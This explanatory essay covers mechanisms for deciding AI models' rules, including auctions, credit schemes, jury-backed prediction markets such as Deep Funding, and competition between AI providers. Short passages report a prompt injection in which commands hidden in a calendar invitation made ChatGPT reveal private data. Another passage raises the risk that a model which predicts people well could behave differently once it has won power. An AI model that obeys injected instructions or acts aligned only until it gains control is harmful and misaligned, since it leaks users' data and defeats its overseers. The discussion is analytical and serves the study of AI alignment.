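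Bidders may also know things that the developer doesn't. A pharmacist, for example, has preferences about medical answers and also knows what goes wrong. According to Soumalias and colleagues, *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) extends their setting to such bidders and works out when a mechanism can get honest reports of both preferences and knowledge, but doesn't cover how to build one in practice.

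VCG faces a different problem when AI agents do the bidding, because it assumes that each bidder has one fixed set of values. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that a language model's preferences can change with the wording of its prompt, and proves that for such agents there are always some prompts that make lying strictly better than honesty. Agents would need stable preferences before they could bid for their users.

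### From advertisers to citizens

Advertisers suit these auctions because they profit from a favourable answer and can estimate its value. Soumalias and colleagues say MOSAIC could work wherever it is reasonable to charge money, but see advertising as the most natural use.

If the bidders were citizens, hardly anyone would pay. Suppose 600 people value frank answers at 1 dollar each and 400 people value guarded ones at 1 dollar each. No one is charged, because removing any one person would not change the result. The threat of a charge still discourages lying. One of the 400 could reverse the result by claiming 300 dollars, but would then have to pay 201 dollars for an outcome they value at 1 dollar. Those who did pay would mostly be bidders with enough at stake to swing a result by themselves, such as companies and campaign groups.

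Bidding on every answer would also be impractical for many people. With 1,000 bidders and a 300-token answer, the token auction needs 300,000 model runs, compared with 300 for an ordinary answer. MOSAIC with 20 candidates needs about 26,000. Citizens would probably have to form groups with one reward model each, as in the mechanism for RLHF, and decide among themselves who pays the group's bill.

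Deciding what to do with the revenue is hard. Returning it to the people who were outvoted would give them a reason to lie, even though it seems fair. In the first example, suppose the developer split A's payment of 4 equally between B and C. If B then claimed 3.9 instead of 3, X would still win, but A's charge would rise to 4.9 and B's half from 2 to 2.45.

If the developer keeps the money, it earns the most from closely fought rules. A pays 4 when the other side would gain 4 from its preferred policy, but only 1 when the other side would gain 1. A developer that also chooses which rules to auction would therefore have a reason to pick divisive ones. Giving the money to people with no say on the rule being auctioned would be safer.

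The reference model's role would also change. In advertising, it protects users from the bidders, but when the users are the bidders, it represents only what the developer would have done anyway. τ then determines how far the public can move the model from that. Someone would have to justify the choice of τ, and leaving that entirely to the developer would make little sense.

### When incomes differ

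VCG payments encourage people to report their willingness to pay honestly. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) defines willingness to pay for an option as the price at which someone would be equally happy paying for it or getting their least favourite option for free. This price depends on how much they care about the result, but also on how much they would miss the money.

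Suppose Ben is well-off and slightly prefers frank answers, for which he would pay 50 dollars. Chloe has been harmed by bad medical advice and cares a great deal about guarded answers, but she can spare only 20 dollars. Both bid honestly and the mechanism works as designed, so frank answers win and Ben pays 20 dollars. But if losing a dollar hurts Chloe ten times as much as it hurts Ben, her 20 dollars represent four times as much benefit as his 50.

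The developer could correct for this by weighting the bids. If Chloe's dollars counted ten times, her bid would be worth 200 against Ben's 50. She would win and pay 5 dollars, because her charge would also be divided by ten. Bidding honestly would still be her best strategy as long as her weight didn't depend on her bid. But the developer would need to check everyone's income and decide how much more a dollar means to a poor person, a comparison between people that prices were supposed to avoid. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, reports a more general result from economics that when money matters more to some people than to others, the best mechanism may ration things instead of selling them to whoever pays most.

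Tight budgets can undermine honest bidding. VCG's incentive to bid honestly depends on the extra amount someone would pay for one option over another staying the same, however much the second option costs. This condition allows a dollar to always matter more to Chloe than to Ben. But it fails if she would pay 15 dollars extra for guarded answers over no answers when the second option is free, and only 5 dollars extra when it already costs her 10, because she would have so little left.

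Ma and colleagues prove that, for decisions with three or more options, even a slight relaxation of VCG's usual assumption rules out most strategyproof mechanisms. If people might have any values that meet the assumption, and a single possible type of person who violates it is added, the only strategyproof mechanisms left are those in which one person picks their favourite option from a fixed price list. The theorem covers non-random mechanisms that could select any option, never pay people, and never leave an honest person worse off than getting their worst option for free. The problem does not arise with two options, which is a good reason to put rules to the public as yes-or-no questions.

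### Credits instead of money

Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the effect of income, but also the penalty for lying. Suppose A, B and C each get 100 credits that expire after the choice between X and Y. If B claims Y is worth 100, Y wins and B pays 4 credits, which B had no other use for. Everyone has the same reason to claim 100, so the auction turns into a majority vote, as quadratic voting did with only one rule on the ballot. Ma and colleagues accordingly list points-based schemes among the cases that don't fit VCG's usual assumption.

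Spending credits involves some trade-off if people can use them for several things at once. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), each buyer divides a fixed budget of credits among several items and wins each item with a probability equal to their share of the credits placed on it. The paper's guarantee about the benefit to buyers holds at equilibrium, where everyone does the best they can given what they expect from others. This is weaker than the VCG guarantee, because people have to guess what others will do. Someone who expects many others to want their favourite item may do better to put credits on their second choice. The items are also private goods, so the result doesn't directly apply to a rule that binds everyone.

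Repeated decisions also give credits value. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that the promise of future service can encourage honesty much as money does, but that a single decision leaves no future service to promise. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) describes a method for shared goods. Everyone starts with a budget of credits for the whole series of decisions. In each round, the organiser runs a mechanism designed for money but deducts the charges in credits. Once someone's budget is smaller than the largest charge they could face, the organiser treats all their later reports as zero.

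This suits a developer who revises a model's rules several times a year. However, users who spend heavily on the early rules could have no say in a more important one later. Credits also lose their value as the last decision approaches, so users have less reason to be honest unless the series has no fixed end. Organisations already use artificial currencies to assign university courses, food bank supplies and cloud computing, according to *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023). These systems hand out separate goods, so their success is weak evidence that credits would work for shared rules.

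A mechanism can also reward honest raters with influence instead of money. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) give raters more weight in later rounds of training if their earlier answers turned out to be accurate. They prove that raters then do best by reporting honestly, even without payments. But the method needs facts to check the answers against, such as data from traffic sensors, and no such data can settle whether a chatbot should give frank medical answers.

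## Markets that predict what people would judge

A mechanism can pay people for accurate answers only if it can check the answers, and no fact settles whether a chatbot should discuss abortion. One way round this is to have a small group of people judge a few cases carefully, and to pay traders or AI models for predicting how the group would judge the rest.

### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed futarchy, a division of labour between voters and traders, under the slogan "vote on values, bet on beliefs". Voters choose a measure of success, and a prediction market is used to find the policy that would do best by that measure. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, so prices reflect what traders expect.

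*AI Safety Research Futarchy*, an announcement from the AI safety startup Geodesic, describes how to use prediction markets to choose between actions. The organiser lists the possible actions and names a measure whose value everyone will know by a later date. Each action gets its own market, where people predict what the measure will be if the organiser takes that action. On a fixed day, the organiser takes the action with the best predicted value and cancels all trades in the other markets. Once the measure is known, the traders who predicted it well make a profit.

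Suppose a developer has to choose between frank and guarded answers about drug doses, and everyone agrees to judge the choice by how many users poison themselves in the following year. Traders expect 40 poisonings under frank answers and 55 under guarded ones, because people who aren't told a dose will guess. The developer chooses frank answers, and a pharmacist who foresaw the result earns money for sharing what they knew. But if some users care about poisonings and others care about being treated as adults, people have to decide how to weigh one against the other before trading starts, because market prices can't settle that.

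Geodesic ran into this problem in October 2025, when it used futarchy to choose three research projects out of nine for a training programme. Research has no share price, so Geodesic averaged the predictions for several outcomes, including whether a post about the project would get 50 upvotes on the forum LessWrong, and whether a paper would get into a top machine learning conference or collect 10 citations within a year. A commenter objected that people who aim for upvotes will find ways to get them without doing better research. Geodesic replied that nobody would gain anything extra from the upvotes, that there were only a few ideas to choose from, and that using several measures limits the damage. That is convincing for nine student projects, but a company that ran its chatbot by one agreed score would have much more reason to push the score up, and more ways to do it.

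*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* proposes a theoretical mechanism that softens Hanson's split by eliciting both what people want and what they expect. But even a market on a factual question can lack an agreed way to settle. The investment firm a16z crypto gives the example of Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, on which people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders disagreed about which account should decide who got paid.

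### A jury in place of the missing fact

Vitalik Buterin's February 2025 essay "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" proposes an open contest that anyone can enter with an AI. Every AI answers all the questions, and a human jury answers a random few. The AIs that agree most with the jury earn rewards, and their answers decide the remaining questions.

*Distilled Human Judgment*, a LessWrong post by an Ethereum Foundation employee, compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but time to grade only 100. Several AIs grade all 1,000, and the AI whose grades come closest to the teacher's on those 100 sets the grades for the rest. Since the AIs don't know which 100 the teacher will grade, they have to grade every assignment carefully.

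Random checks are good at catching common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If an AI gives absurd grades to 50 of 1,000 assignments and a teacher checks 100 at random, the chance of missing all 50 is less than 1%. If the AI gives only one absurd grade, the chance of missing it is 90%. Some of the worst things a chatbot could do, such as helping someone build a bomb, come up in a tiny share of conversations, so a developer would have to check those cases on purpose.

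Buterin wants a contest because he thinks a single AI in charge would be too easy to trick. The Daily Hodl (2025) reports his reaction to an experiment by Eito Miyamura, which found that commands hidden in a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT reveal private data. If one AI distributed funding, Buterin wrote, people would hide instructions such as "gimme all the money" wherever it might read them. In an open contest, anyone can inspect a rival's model, and a model that follows such instructions loses its reward if the jury checks the case.

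*Distilled Human Judgment* applies the idea to AI alignment. Executives at a company would make some decisions themselves, competing models would answer all of them, and only the models that predicted the executives well would get any power. The post quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who defines an AI as aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. But the contest only tests whether a model can predict people's decisions. A model could do that perfectly without caring what they want, and it might behave differently once it had won.

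Buterin's proposal resembles current practice in RLHF, where a reward model already stands in for human raters. It adds competition between models and a check on cases the models haven't seen. The quality of the results still depends on the judgment of the people who make the comparisons.

### Deep Funding

The main trial of the idea is Deep Funding, which divides real money among open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on. It has never been used to set a rule for an AI. Its jurors began work in December 2024, two months before Buterin's essay.

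The first task was to divide the credit for Ethereum among 34 core projects, and to estimate how much of each project's credit belongs to the software it depends on. This covered about 4,300 code repositories, and models had to give a percentage for every link. The organisers planned for 50 to 70 jurors, who answered only questions of the form "is A or B more important to C, and how many times more?"

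According to Pairwise, the project behind the jurors' voting tool, Buterin put up $250,000. Of this, $170,000 was for the software projects, $40,000 for models that agreed with the jury and $40,000 for innovative open-source models. *Distilled Human Judgment* later put the model builders' prize pool at $30,000 and said that a model that made up 30% of the final blend earned 30% of the prize.

The scoring rule compares ratios. If a juror thinks A is r times as valuable as B, and a model gives them weights w(A) and w(B), the model's error on that pair is:

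[log(w(A) / w(B)) − log r]²

Suppose the juror rates A at 4 times B, and the model gives A 6% and B 3%, a ratio of 2. The error is 0.48. If the model gave B 1.5%, the ratio would be 4 and the error would be zero. The model with the lowest error across all the jury's comparisons wins.

The contest later narrowed to 45 top-level repositories. *Ethereum Deep Funding*, a page by Drips, a platform that passes on the money, lists 629 comparisons from about 40 jurors, while the organisers report 650 or 700. There were 30 entries, and some of the builders explained their entries in a forum thread, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. One builder used no information about the software and had a computer find the 45 weights that best fitted the jurors' published answers.

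David Gasquez took nearly the opposite approach. He had nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude, compare the projects in pairs, and turned their 612 answers into weights. He led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jury's answers, and adding them didn't improve his score. Drips then based its split of the money on his winning model. But he also found that a simple fit to the jurors' answers would have placed in the top three.

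So AI models can imitate this jury cheaply, as Buterin's proposal requires, but it is less clear why. The models and the jurors may both have understood the software, or they may have read the same opinions about it.

### How the jurors judged

By the end of March 2025, 51 jurors had made 611 comparisons. Some compared Ethereum's core projects, which are all fairly important. Others compared the software those projects depend on, which ranges from vital cryptography to minor scripts.

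| | Core projects (similar) | Underlying software (dissimilar) |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 30 | 21 |
| Comparisons | 402 | 209 |
| Pairs that exactly two jurors judged | 60 | 28 |
| How often those two chose the same side | 63% | 89% |
| Median time per comparison | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 63% agreement on only 60 pairs is barely distinguishable from chance. If every pair had a right answer and jurors made independent mistakes, these figures would mean that a juror was right about three-quarters of the time on similar projects and 94% of the time on dissimilar ones. But jurors can also agree because they share a prejudice. The organisers had disagreed over whether a comparison should take five seconds or ten minutes, and slower jurors gave much the same kind of answers as faster ones. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether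 the slower answers were better.

Jurors had more trouble saying how many times more valuable one project was than saying which was more valuable. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes what Niemerg learned from the first round when he built a new app for the jury. The median juror said the better project was 5 times as valuable, but the weights that best fit everyone's answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. Gasquez found that no juror contradicted themselves about the order of projects, but some did about the ratios. For example, a juror might say that A was worth three times B and B twice C, and then that A was worth only twice C rather than six times.

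This casts doubt on the hope that a jury could supply the strength of preference that ordinary votes leave out, since jurors, like survey respondents, give up nothing by stating a large number. The organisers considered asking only which project was better, but kept the ratios because they feared that the money would otherwise spread too evenly and reward people for splitting one project into several.

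Large ratios also give careless jurors a lot of power. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. Under the squared rule, a model that predicted a ratio of 2 would have an error of about 39 on that answer, 80 times its error in the earlier example. After the organisers combined this answer with the others, Solidity stood to receive roughly a quarter of all the funding, and the juror could not see this in the app. When Gasquez removed the answers of one juror, who had made 17 of the 407 comparisons in the contest's training data, the projects' weights changed by 34% on average. Removing any other juror's answers changed them by about 5% at most.

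The prediction market uses Huber loss, which stops squaring errors once they pass a threshold. If the threshold were 1, the 999 answer would count about 24 times as much as the ordinary miss instead of 80. That is an improvement, but Gasquez points out in later notes, *Deep Funding*, that the choice of formula greatly affects who gets paid and that there is little process for choosing it. In the pilot, Huber loss gave one repository 30% of the total, which jurors thought unreasonable.

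### From a contest to a market

The organisers then turned the contest into a prediction market. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that contestants could enter several models and collect a prize for whichever happened to do well. In a market, people have to put money behind each prediction, and they can limit their trades to the projects they know about.

Each project has a token that pays a fraction of a dollar equal to the share of the credit the jury gives that project. If a token costs 5 cents, a trader who expects the jury to give the project 8% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up towards 8 cents. Anyone can exchange a dollar for one token of every project, and together these tokens pay exactly a dollar, so the prices add up to about a dollar and can serve as percentages for dividing the money. For the lower levels, the jury examines only some projects, and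 traders don't know which ones in advance.

The organisers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, reports that the pilot market on the same 45 repositories attracted over $10,000 in predictions. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers had put in about $44,000 so that traders always had someone to trade with, and got about $38,000 back. They regard the difference as the cost of the information. The profits show that some people's predictions of the jury's decisions were more accurate than the starting prices.

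A larger round followed on Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source work, with $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories and their dependencies. Three kinds of market determine the split. If the first gives a project 10%, the project receives $35,000. If the second puts the project's "originality" at 80%, the project keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000, which the third divides among the software it depends on. The organisers used the winning model from the pilot to select new projects, with some manual exclusions, and to set the starting prices. They also added their own repository by hand.

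At the time of the update, traders had placed only about $1,500 in trades, and about 50 evaluators had supplied about 500 judgements. The market was due to settle after Gitcoin's next round, so the update does not include final payments.

The organisers argue that cheating would be expensive. A project could buy tokens to push its originality up to 100%, but if the jury then said 80%, each token would pay only 80 cents and whoever had bet against the project would profit. However, the project in the example above would gain $7,000 by keeping everything and lose at most 20 cents per token, so cheating would be profitable if the project could hold the price up with fewer than 35,000 tokens. That seems possible with so little trading. The round's terms, which Gitcoin published, therefore let an evaluator's judgement replace the market price if the organisers suspect manipulation. This is sensible,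 but it means that people again decide the disputed cases.

### Predicting the jury, mistakes included

Traders earn money by predicting what the jury will say, whether or not the jury is right. In Yeung and colleagues' formula, a perfectly informed trader will buy or sell until the price equals w + b, where w is a project's true share of the credit and b is the jury's average bias. They concede that w "cannot be measured in practice". If a famous project deserves 5% of the credit but jurors tend to give famous projects 2 percentage points too much, the price will be 7%.

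They reply that the organisers can hide who the jurors are until trading ends. Traders who don't know the jurors' bias can't bet on it, so their best guess is w. The price might then be more accurate than the jury itself, because a jury with so few members is bound to make random errors.

This works for one juror's quirks, but not for a bias that anyone could guess from the kind of people who serve on such juries, because b then has a predictable direction even when the names are secret. Traders can also study the answers the organisers have published from earlier rounds.

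In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, contestants from 2026 describe how they studied the jury. For the lowest level, the jury's app showed software maintainers a list of weights that an AI had already filled in. Anas, one of the entrants, reasoned that most jurors would change only a few of these weights, so he based his prediction mainly on them. A second entrant's model also relied mostly on them, with a dependency's rank in the AI's list accounting for 60% of the model's predictive gain. A third, Ash, made no progress in a month and over 50 submissions. The organisers then released the jury's actual weights for three projects, the only three used to calculate the public score. Ash studied the errors on those three, wrote prompts that told a language model how to reason about them, and cut the error from 0.36 to 0.075. How well that carries over to the other 80 projects depends on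 jury data that the organisers had held back.

At the top level, Limonada created synthetic jurors by adding noise to estimated scores, and looked for rankings that held up whichever jurors were used. Anas tried ranking each project by how much other software depends on it, a fairly natural measure of importance. His ranking correlated slightly negatively with the jury's weights (−0.13), so he dropped it and concluded that dependence was "the wrong signal". The jury may have had good reasons for its weights, since it favoured finished programs and specifications that no other software is built on. But a contestant trying to win would have had to drop the measure even if it had revealed a real blind spot in the jury.

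The AI suggestions also create a circle, because the jury is supposed to steer the AIs but sees an AI's answer before giving its own. When jurors compare two core projects in Niemerg's app, they see which one an AI would choose and by what ratio. Niemerg based those suggestions on weights that Gasquez had made, and told the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. He says the suggestions are meant to give jurors a sense of scale, and that jurors are free to push back. He also invited other model builders to supply rival suggestions, but none had done so. Jurors liked the app's AI summaries of each project best of all, and maintainers did overrule the pre-filled weights, in one case because the AI didn't know about planned work on Ethereum. An easy way to measure the suggestions' influence would be to hide them from half of the jurors.

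Recruiting evaluators was harder than designing the screen. Buterin shared the app's launch in December 2025, and three months later about 50 people had logged in and 20 had finished. Most of the useful data came from personal requests, and the best of it came from Mehta sitting down with maintainers one at a time. Unlike traders, who can make money, evaluators get only recognition. Niemerg recommends requiring every project to supply a juror before it can receive funds. That would bring in people who know the software, but they would also be judging their competitors. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* lists bias among evaluators with a stake in the result as an open problem.

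A committee of three makes the final decision on which judgements count, and accepts only those with a strong rationale. One member is Mehta, who helps run the round, and the other two come from a guild whose repositories are competing for the money. The organisers call this a stopgap, admit that the committee "holds significant power" and have asked for better ideas. A developer that used such a jury for a chatbot's rules would face the same concern about the power and interests of whoever could reject an answer on abortion.

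### No answer key

Gitcoin has also run a contest in which predictions did get checked against an outside fact. In early 2025, before one of its funding rounds opened, model builders had 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million would be divided among the projects. The *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports 11 valid entries. The best had an error of 0.016 and the worst 0.034, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. The winning models mostly used data such as how many people had given to a project before and how much each had given.

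Here anyone could see who had predicted well. But the models were predicting what people gave, and donors may back a project because it is popular. One of the organisers suggested that the models' errors could therefore be useful. If a popular but ineffective project did well with donors and badly in the predictions, the funder could choose the models' list. The funder would still need some reason to think that list was better. The retrospective says that the rules for choosing between lists are unfinished, and that operators might pick whichever list favours their associates.

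Deep Funding has no such fact. Gasquez asks in his notes what the project is trying to maximise, and why the organisers don't skip the market and pay out according to the jury's comparisons. Niemerg answers the second question by arguing that a market needs less data, because traders will set prices even for projects that the jury never examines. This is a real advantage, since entrants in the 2026 contest had to weigh 3,677 links between 83 projects and their dependencies, and the organisers had released jury weights for only three of those projects.

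Gasquez also wants claims that someone could prove wrong, and at least one of the organisers' claims, that the market filters out the jury's random errors, could be tested. If it is true, the market's prices should match the verdict of a second, independent jury better than the first jury's averages do. This test would not expose a bias that both juries shared, but it would show whether the market improves on the first jury's averages.

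The organisers also have a reply that doesn't depend on accuracy. They compare funding to an election, which people generally accept even when their candidate loses, and say that a good mechanism is one whose results people accept even if they disagree with them. This seems a better defence for decisions about AI, where it is doubtful that a true weight exists. It makes the choice of jurors crucial, because people are unlikely to accept predictions of what a jury would decide if they wouldn't accept the jury itself. It also needs evidence that people do accept the results. The organisers' update measures success by counting evaluators, judgements, traders and money, but doesn't cover whether the projects that lost out thought the result was fair.

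### Betting on which proposal will win

The LessWrong post *We are Peacecraft.ai!* announced an as yet unfunded organisation that would run "coordination markets" on matters of opinion without a jury. People would bet on competing drafts of a proposal, and the bets would pay out when one of the drafts became reality. In the post's example, people bet on proposals for new housing in Berkeley, and a bet pays out once the building opens to tenants. Alongside the market, an online voting system would measure public support and let people pass their votes to others.

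The bets are meant to influence the result. According to the post, building a winning coalition is mostly a matter of showing that you already have one, and a high price would show that. Rich people could influence the outcome slightly, but if they backed proposals that nobody else wanted, they would lose their money and have less to bet next time.

Traders who want to make money should bet on the outcome they expect, even if they dislike it. Suppose Chloe wants a chatbot to give guarded medical answers but thinks frank answers have an 80% chance of winning. If a contract that pays a dollar when frank answers win costs 60 cents, she can expect to make 20 cents on each one. Buying it raises the price, which makes frank answers look more popular and helps defeat the rule she wants. The price shows which side traders think has the power to win. A proposal might even win mainly because early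 bets made it look certain to win.

The author hoped that such markets would help discover human values, so that developers could align AI with them. A commenter replied that even a smoothly running system wouldn't reveal them or stop people from having incompatible values. The author answered that human values are whatever people think they are, and later agreed that people will always hold incompatible ones. Others advised choosing between working on AI alignment and settling human conflicts, and the author chose to focus on settling conflicts.

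## Competition between AI providers for users or for public rewards

Bidding, voting and trading all demand time and attention from the public. Two other proposals put more of the burden on the companies that supply AI. In one, companies compete to influence users, who can always turn to a rival for advice. In the other, the public sets goals and pays whichever company meets them.

### One biased adviser

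Suppose a drug helps 30 out of every 100 patients, and a doctor can't tell which 30. Without advice, she prescribes it to nobody, which is the right choice for 70 patients. The drug's maker offers her an AI that can tell, but designs it to sell as much of the drug as possible. The AI recommends the drug for the 30 patients it helps and for 30 others. If the doctor follows its recommendations, she makes the right choice for those first 30 patients and for the 40 who don't get the drug. That is 70 again, so she does no worse than by ignoring the AI, and the maker gets 60 prescriptions instead of none.

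Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, analyse an AI whose goal is to make a user answer yes to as many yes-or-no questions as possible. They prove that if the questions are unrelated, the user gets no more answers right than she would without the AI. If the questions are related, she may do better, but by no more than 50%. The largest gain in their examples is about 26%.

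### Two biased advisers

A second AI with a different bias can change this. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can consult several AIs, each from a company with its own aims. The companies first fix how their AIs will behave, as a developer does by training and releasing a model. The user, who knows from experience how each AI behaves, consults them and then acts. Every company cares what she does, whether or not she used its AI.

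The main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, is close to the user's utility. The two may differ by a constant, which doesn't affect anyone's choices, plus an error of at most ε.

Suppose drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B for the other 40%. Two numbers describe what each party wants. The first is the value it puts on a patient getting the right drug, and the second is the extra value it puts on selling A rather than B. The doctor is at (10, 0), since she cares only about the patient. A's maker is at (10, 15) and B's maker is at (10, −15). The midpoint between the two makers is (10, 0), the same as the doctor's position, so the condition holds. It can also hold when the biases are unequal. If B's maker were at (10, −5), a mix of one quarter A's maker and three quarters B's maker would give (10, 0).

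Now replace B's maker with a pharmacy chain that also earns more from drug A, at (10, 12). Every mix of A's maker and the chain has a second number between 12 and 15, so no mix comes near the doctor's 0 and the condition fails. The table shows each party's average utility per patient, with the makers' bonuses counted only when they sell their own drug:

| What the doctor learns | Doctor | A's maker | B's maker | Pharmacy chain |
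|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she always prescribes A | 6 | 21 | 6 | 18 |
| Which drug suits each patient | 10 | 19 | 16 | 17.2 |

If the doctor's advisers are the two makers, B's maker will tell her the truth because it gains 10 by doing so, and A's maker can't stop it. But if her advisers are A's maker and the pharmacy chain, both lose by telling the truth, so neither does, and she prescribes the wrong drug to 40% of her patients. Adding ten more companies that favoured drug A this strongly would not change that.

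The general proof works the same way. When a weighted sum of the companies' utilities matches the user's utility, anything that makes her better off raises that sum, so at least one company gains from it. That company would change its AI, so bad advice can't persist in equilibrium, where no company gains by changing its AI on its own. The user doesn't need to know the weights, or even that they exist.

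### How much the theorems promise

In the most practical version, the user tries out every AI and then relies only on the best one, as a hospital might before signing a contract. In every equilibrium, her utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would have given her. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error (ε) of 0.05 lowers her utility by at most 0.1. The same bound holds if she consults all the AIs for every decision, provided that one perfectly aligned AI could have led her to the best decision.

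A further theorem covers cases where even a perfectly aligned AI could give her only approximate estimates. She has to report her own estimates honestly as she goes and favour better options without always choosing the best. Her knowledge and the AIs' must also overlap in a particular way. The guarantee improves as the conversations get longer, but very slowly. With two options, the formulas require nearly 8 quadrillion rounds of conversation to bring her estimates within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability. This is a worst-case bound and real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem guarantees little for a chat of ordinary length.

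### Are real AIs different enough?

Collina and colleagues tested the mix condition on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They created 100 AIs by rewording one prompt to GPT-4.1 mini, and used the same model, answering as an everyday person, to produce the "human" moral ratings. The mix that best matched these ratings had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single AI. The experiment shows that mixing can cancel out differences in wording, which is much easier than cancelling out differences between companies.

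A second test used real people's average ratings of films. The best weighted mix reduced the error by 71%, or by 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. A simple average of all 100 AIs did worse than the best single AI, so the choice of weights matters. In a third test, on American opinion surveys, mixes of nine language models usually came closer to individual respondents' answers than any single model did.

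Variety could also arise by accident. If every developer aims at the user's values and misses at random, the average of many attempts will be close to those values. By the paper's formula, with 10 possible actions and 10 possible states of the world, 415 AIs are enough to bring the error within 0.1 with 95% probability. This requires the AIs' errors to be independent, but models trained on much the same text probably share many errors.

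The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six invented companies. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second company usually helped her a lot. No experiment has yet involved real companies adjusting their models in response to one another.

### What can go wrong

Variety is enough only if the companies also respond to each other. Suppose two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge takes advice from a prosecutor's AI and a defence lawyer's AI. The judge's utility is the sum of theirs, so the variety condition holds, but each AI's designer ignores the other. The prosecutor's AI reveals nothing, since a judge with no other information would convict anyway. The defence AI labels every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge acquits everyone with that label and reaches the right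 verdict in two-thirds of cases, no better than convicting everybody.

Finding an equilibrium may also be unrealistically hard. Yachbes and Tardos cite earlier work showing that, with several advisers, even computing one adviser's best response can be intractable.

The model also leaves out subscriptions: its companies care about what the user does but earn nothing when she chooses them. A real company might win more customers by flattering them than by improving their decisions. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the user judges every AI correctly and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. More accurate products don't guarantee better results either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a study in which competition between more accurate predictors could lower overall welfare.

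Users who let an AI agent judge for them may be especially vulnerable. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes online platforms that adjust their rankings while sellers adjust their product descriptions. Without any agreement, both end up exploiting the same weakness in customers' AI shopping agents, which are too easily swayed by where information appears. Better-aligned agents reduced the harm only modestly. The companies have the same incentives here, as A's maker and the pharmacy chain did.

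### Many users in one market

The first theorems cover one user, or many users who want the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend them to users who want different things in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They find that the outcome depends heavily on whether companies can treat users differently, for example through a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

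If companies can personalise their advice, competition works for each user separately. When Ana gets poor advice, some company gains by improving its advice to her alone. This requires the mix condition to hold for every user and the companies' aims to split into a separate part for each user, though only some of the companies need to meet these conditions.

If each company must offer everyone the same model, as with a model that anyone can download, everybody may end up with useless advice. Suppose one company gains 1 if Ana acts on the truth and 2 if Ben learns too little to act, while a second company has the opposite preferences. Neither can inform one user without informing the other, so both prefer to say nothing. Collina and colleagues prove that users can lose almost everything this way. (The same example also has a good equilibrium, in which both companies tell the truth because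 neither can silence the other.)

The guarantee can still hold for a single model under a stricter condition, which is that each company's utility is a mix of its users' utilities and the company can reveal everything it knows. But adding one user with different preferences can end this guarantee, whereas with personalised models the original users keep theirs.

The team tested both conditions on the opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The stricter condition's error was 30–40% larger, and its guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how well at least one company serves each group. With only one model, this factor ranged from about 7 to over 10,000. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the factor.

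### When the user wants to harm somebody

Suppose Greg wants an AI to find out where his former partner lives, and she has moved to get away from him. An AI perfectly aligned with Greg would help. If every company would rather he failed, no weighted combination of their utilities matches his, so the theorem doesn't guarantee him help. But if a company that gains whenever customers get what they ask for enters the market, its utility alone matches Greg's, so the theorem's condition holds and he gets the address. Variety among companies protects users from biased advice, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will help Greg.

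Greg's former partner may use an AI herself, and competition might get her excellent advice on how to stay hidden. But in the model, each user's utility depends only on their own action and the state of the world, so the model doesn't count how Greg's action affects her. It also leaves out the preferences of anyone who objects to what an AI tells other people.

Protecting her requires a rule that binds every provider. Where to draw that rule is a shared decision, which personal prices and quadratic voting are meant to settle. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a 2026 proposal from the nonprofit One Project, similarly argues that safety rules have to apply to all companies because none can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals.

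### Paying for public goals

The proposal would also change what companies compete for. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery would set the goals, and an expert body would turn them into standards. Governments and public institutions would then commission AI that meets those standards, a practice One Project calls democratic procurement. They might pay for tutors that help children learn rather than keep them looking at a screen, or for medical AI that improves patients' health rather than insurance payments.

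Some of the money would come from ordinary public budgets. One Project also wants a "public AI dividend", a share of the productivity gains from AI, with residents deciding how to spend it. Companies that train models on humanity's collective knowledge would also have to devote a significant share of their resources to public priorities, much as American broadcasters once had to serve the public in return for using the airwaves. One Project acknowledges that lobbying gradually made the broadcasters' obligations meaningless, so it wants the public to own part of the AI companies as well.

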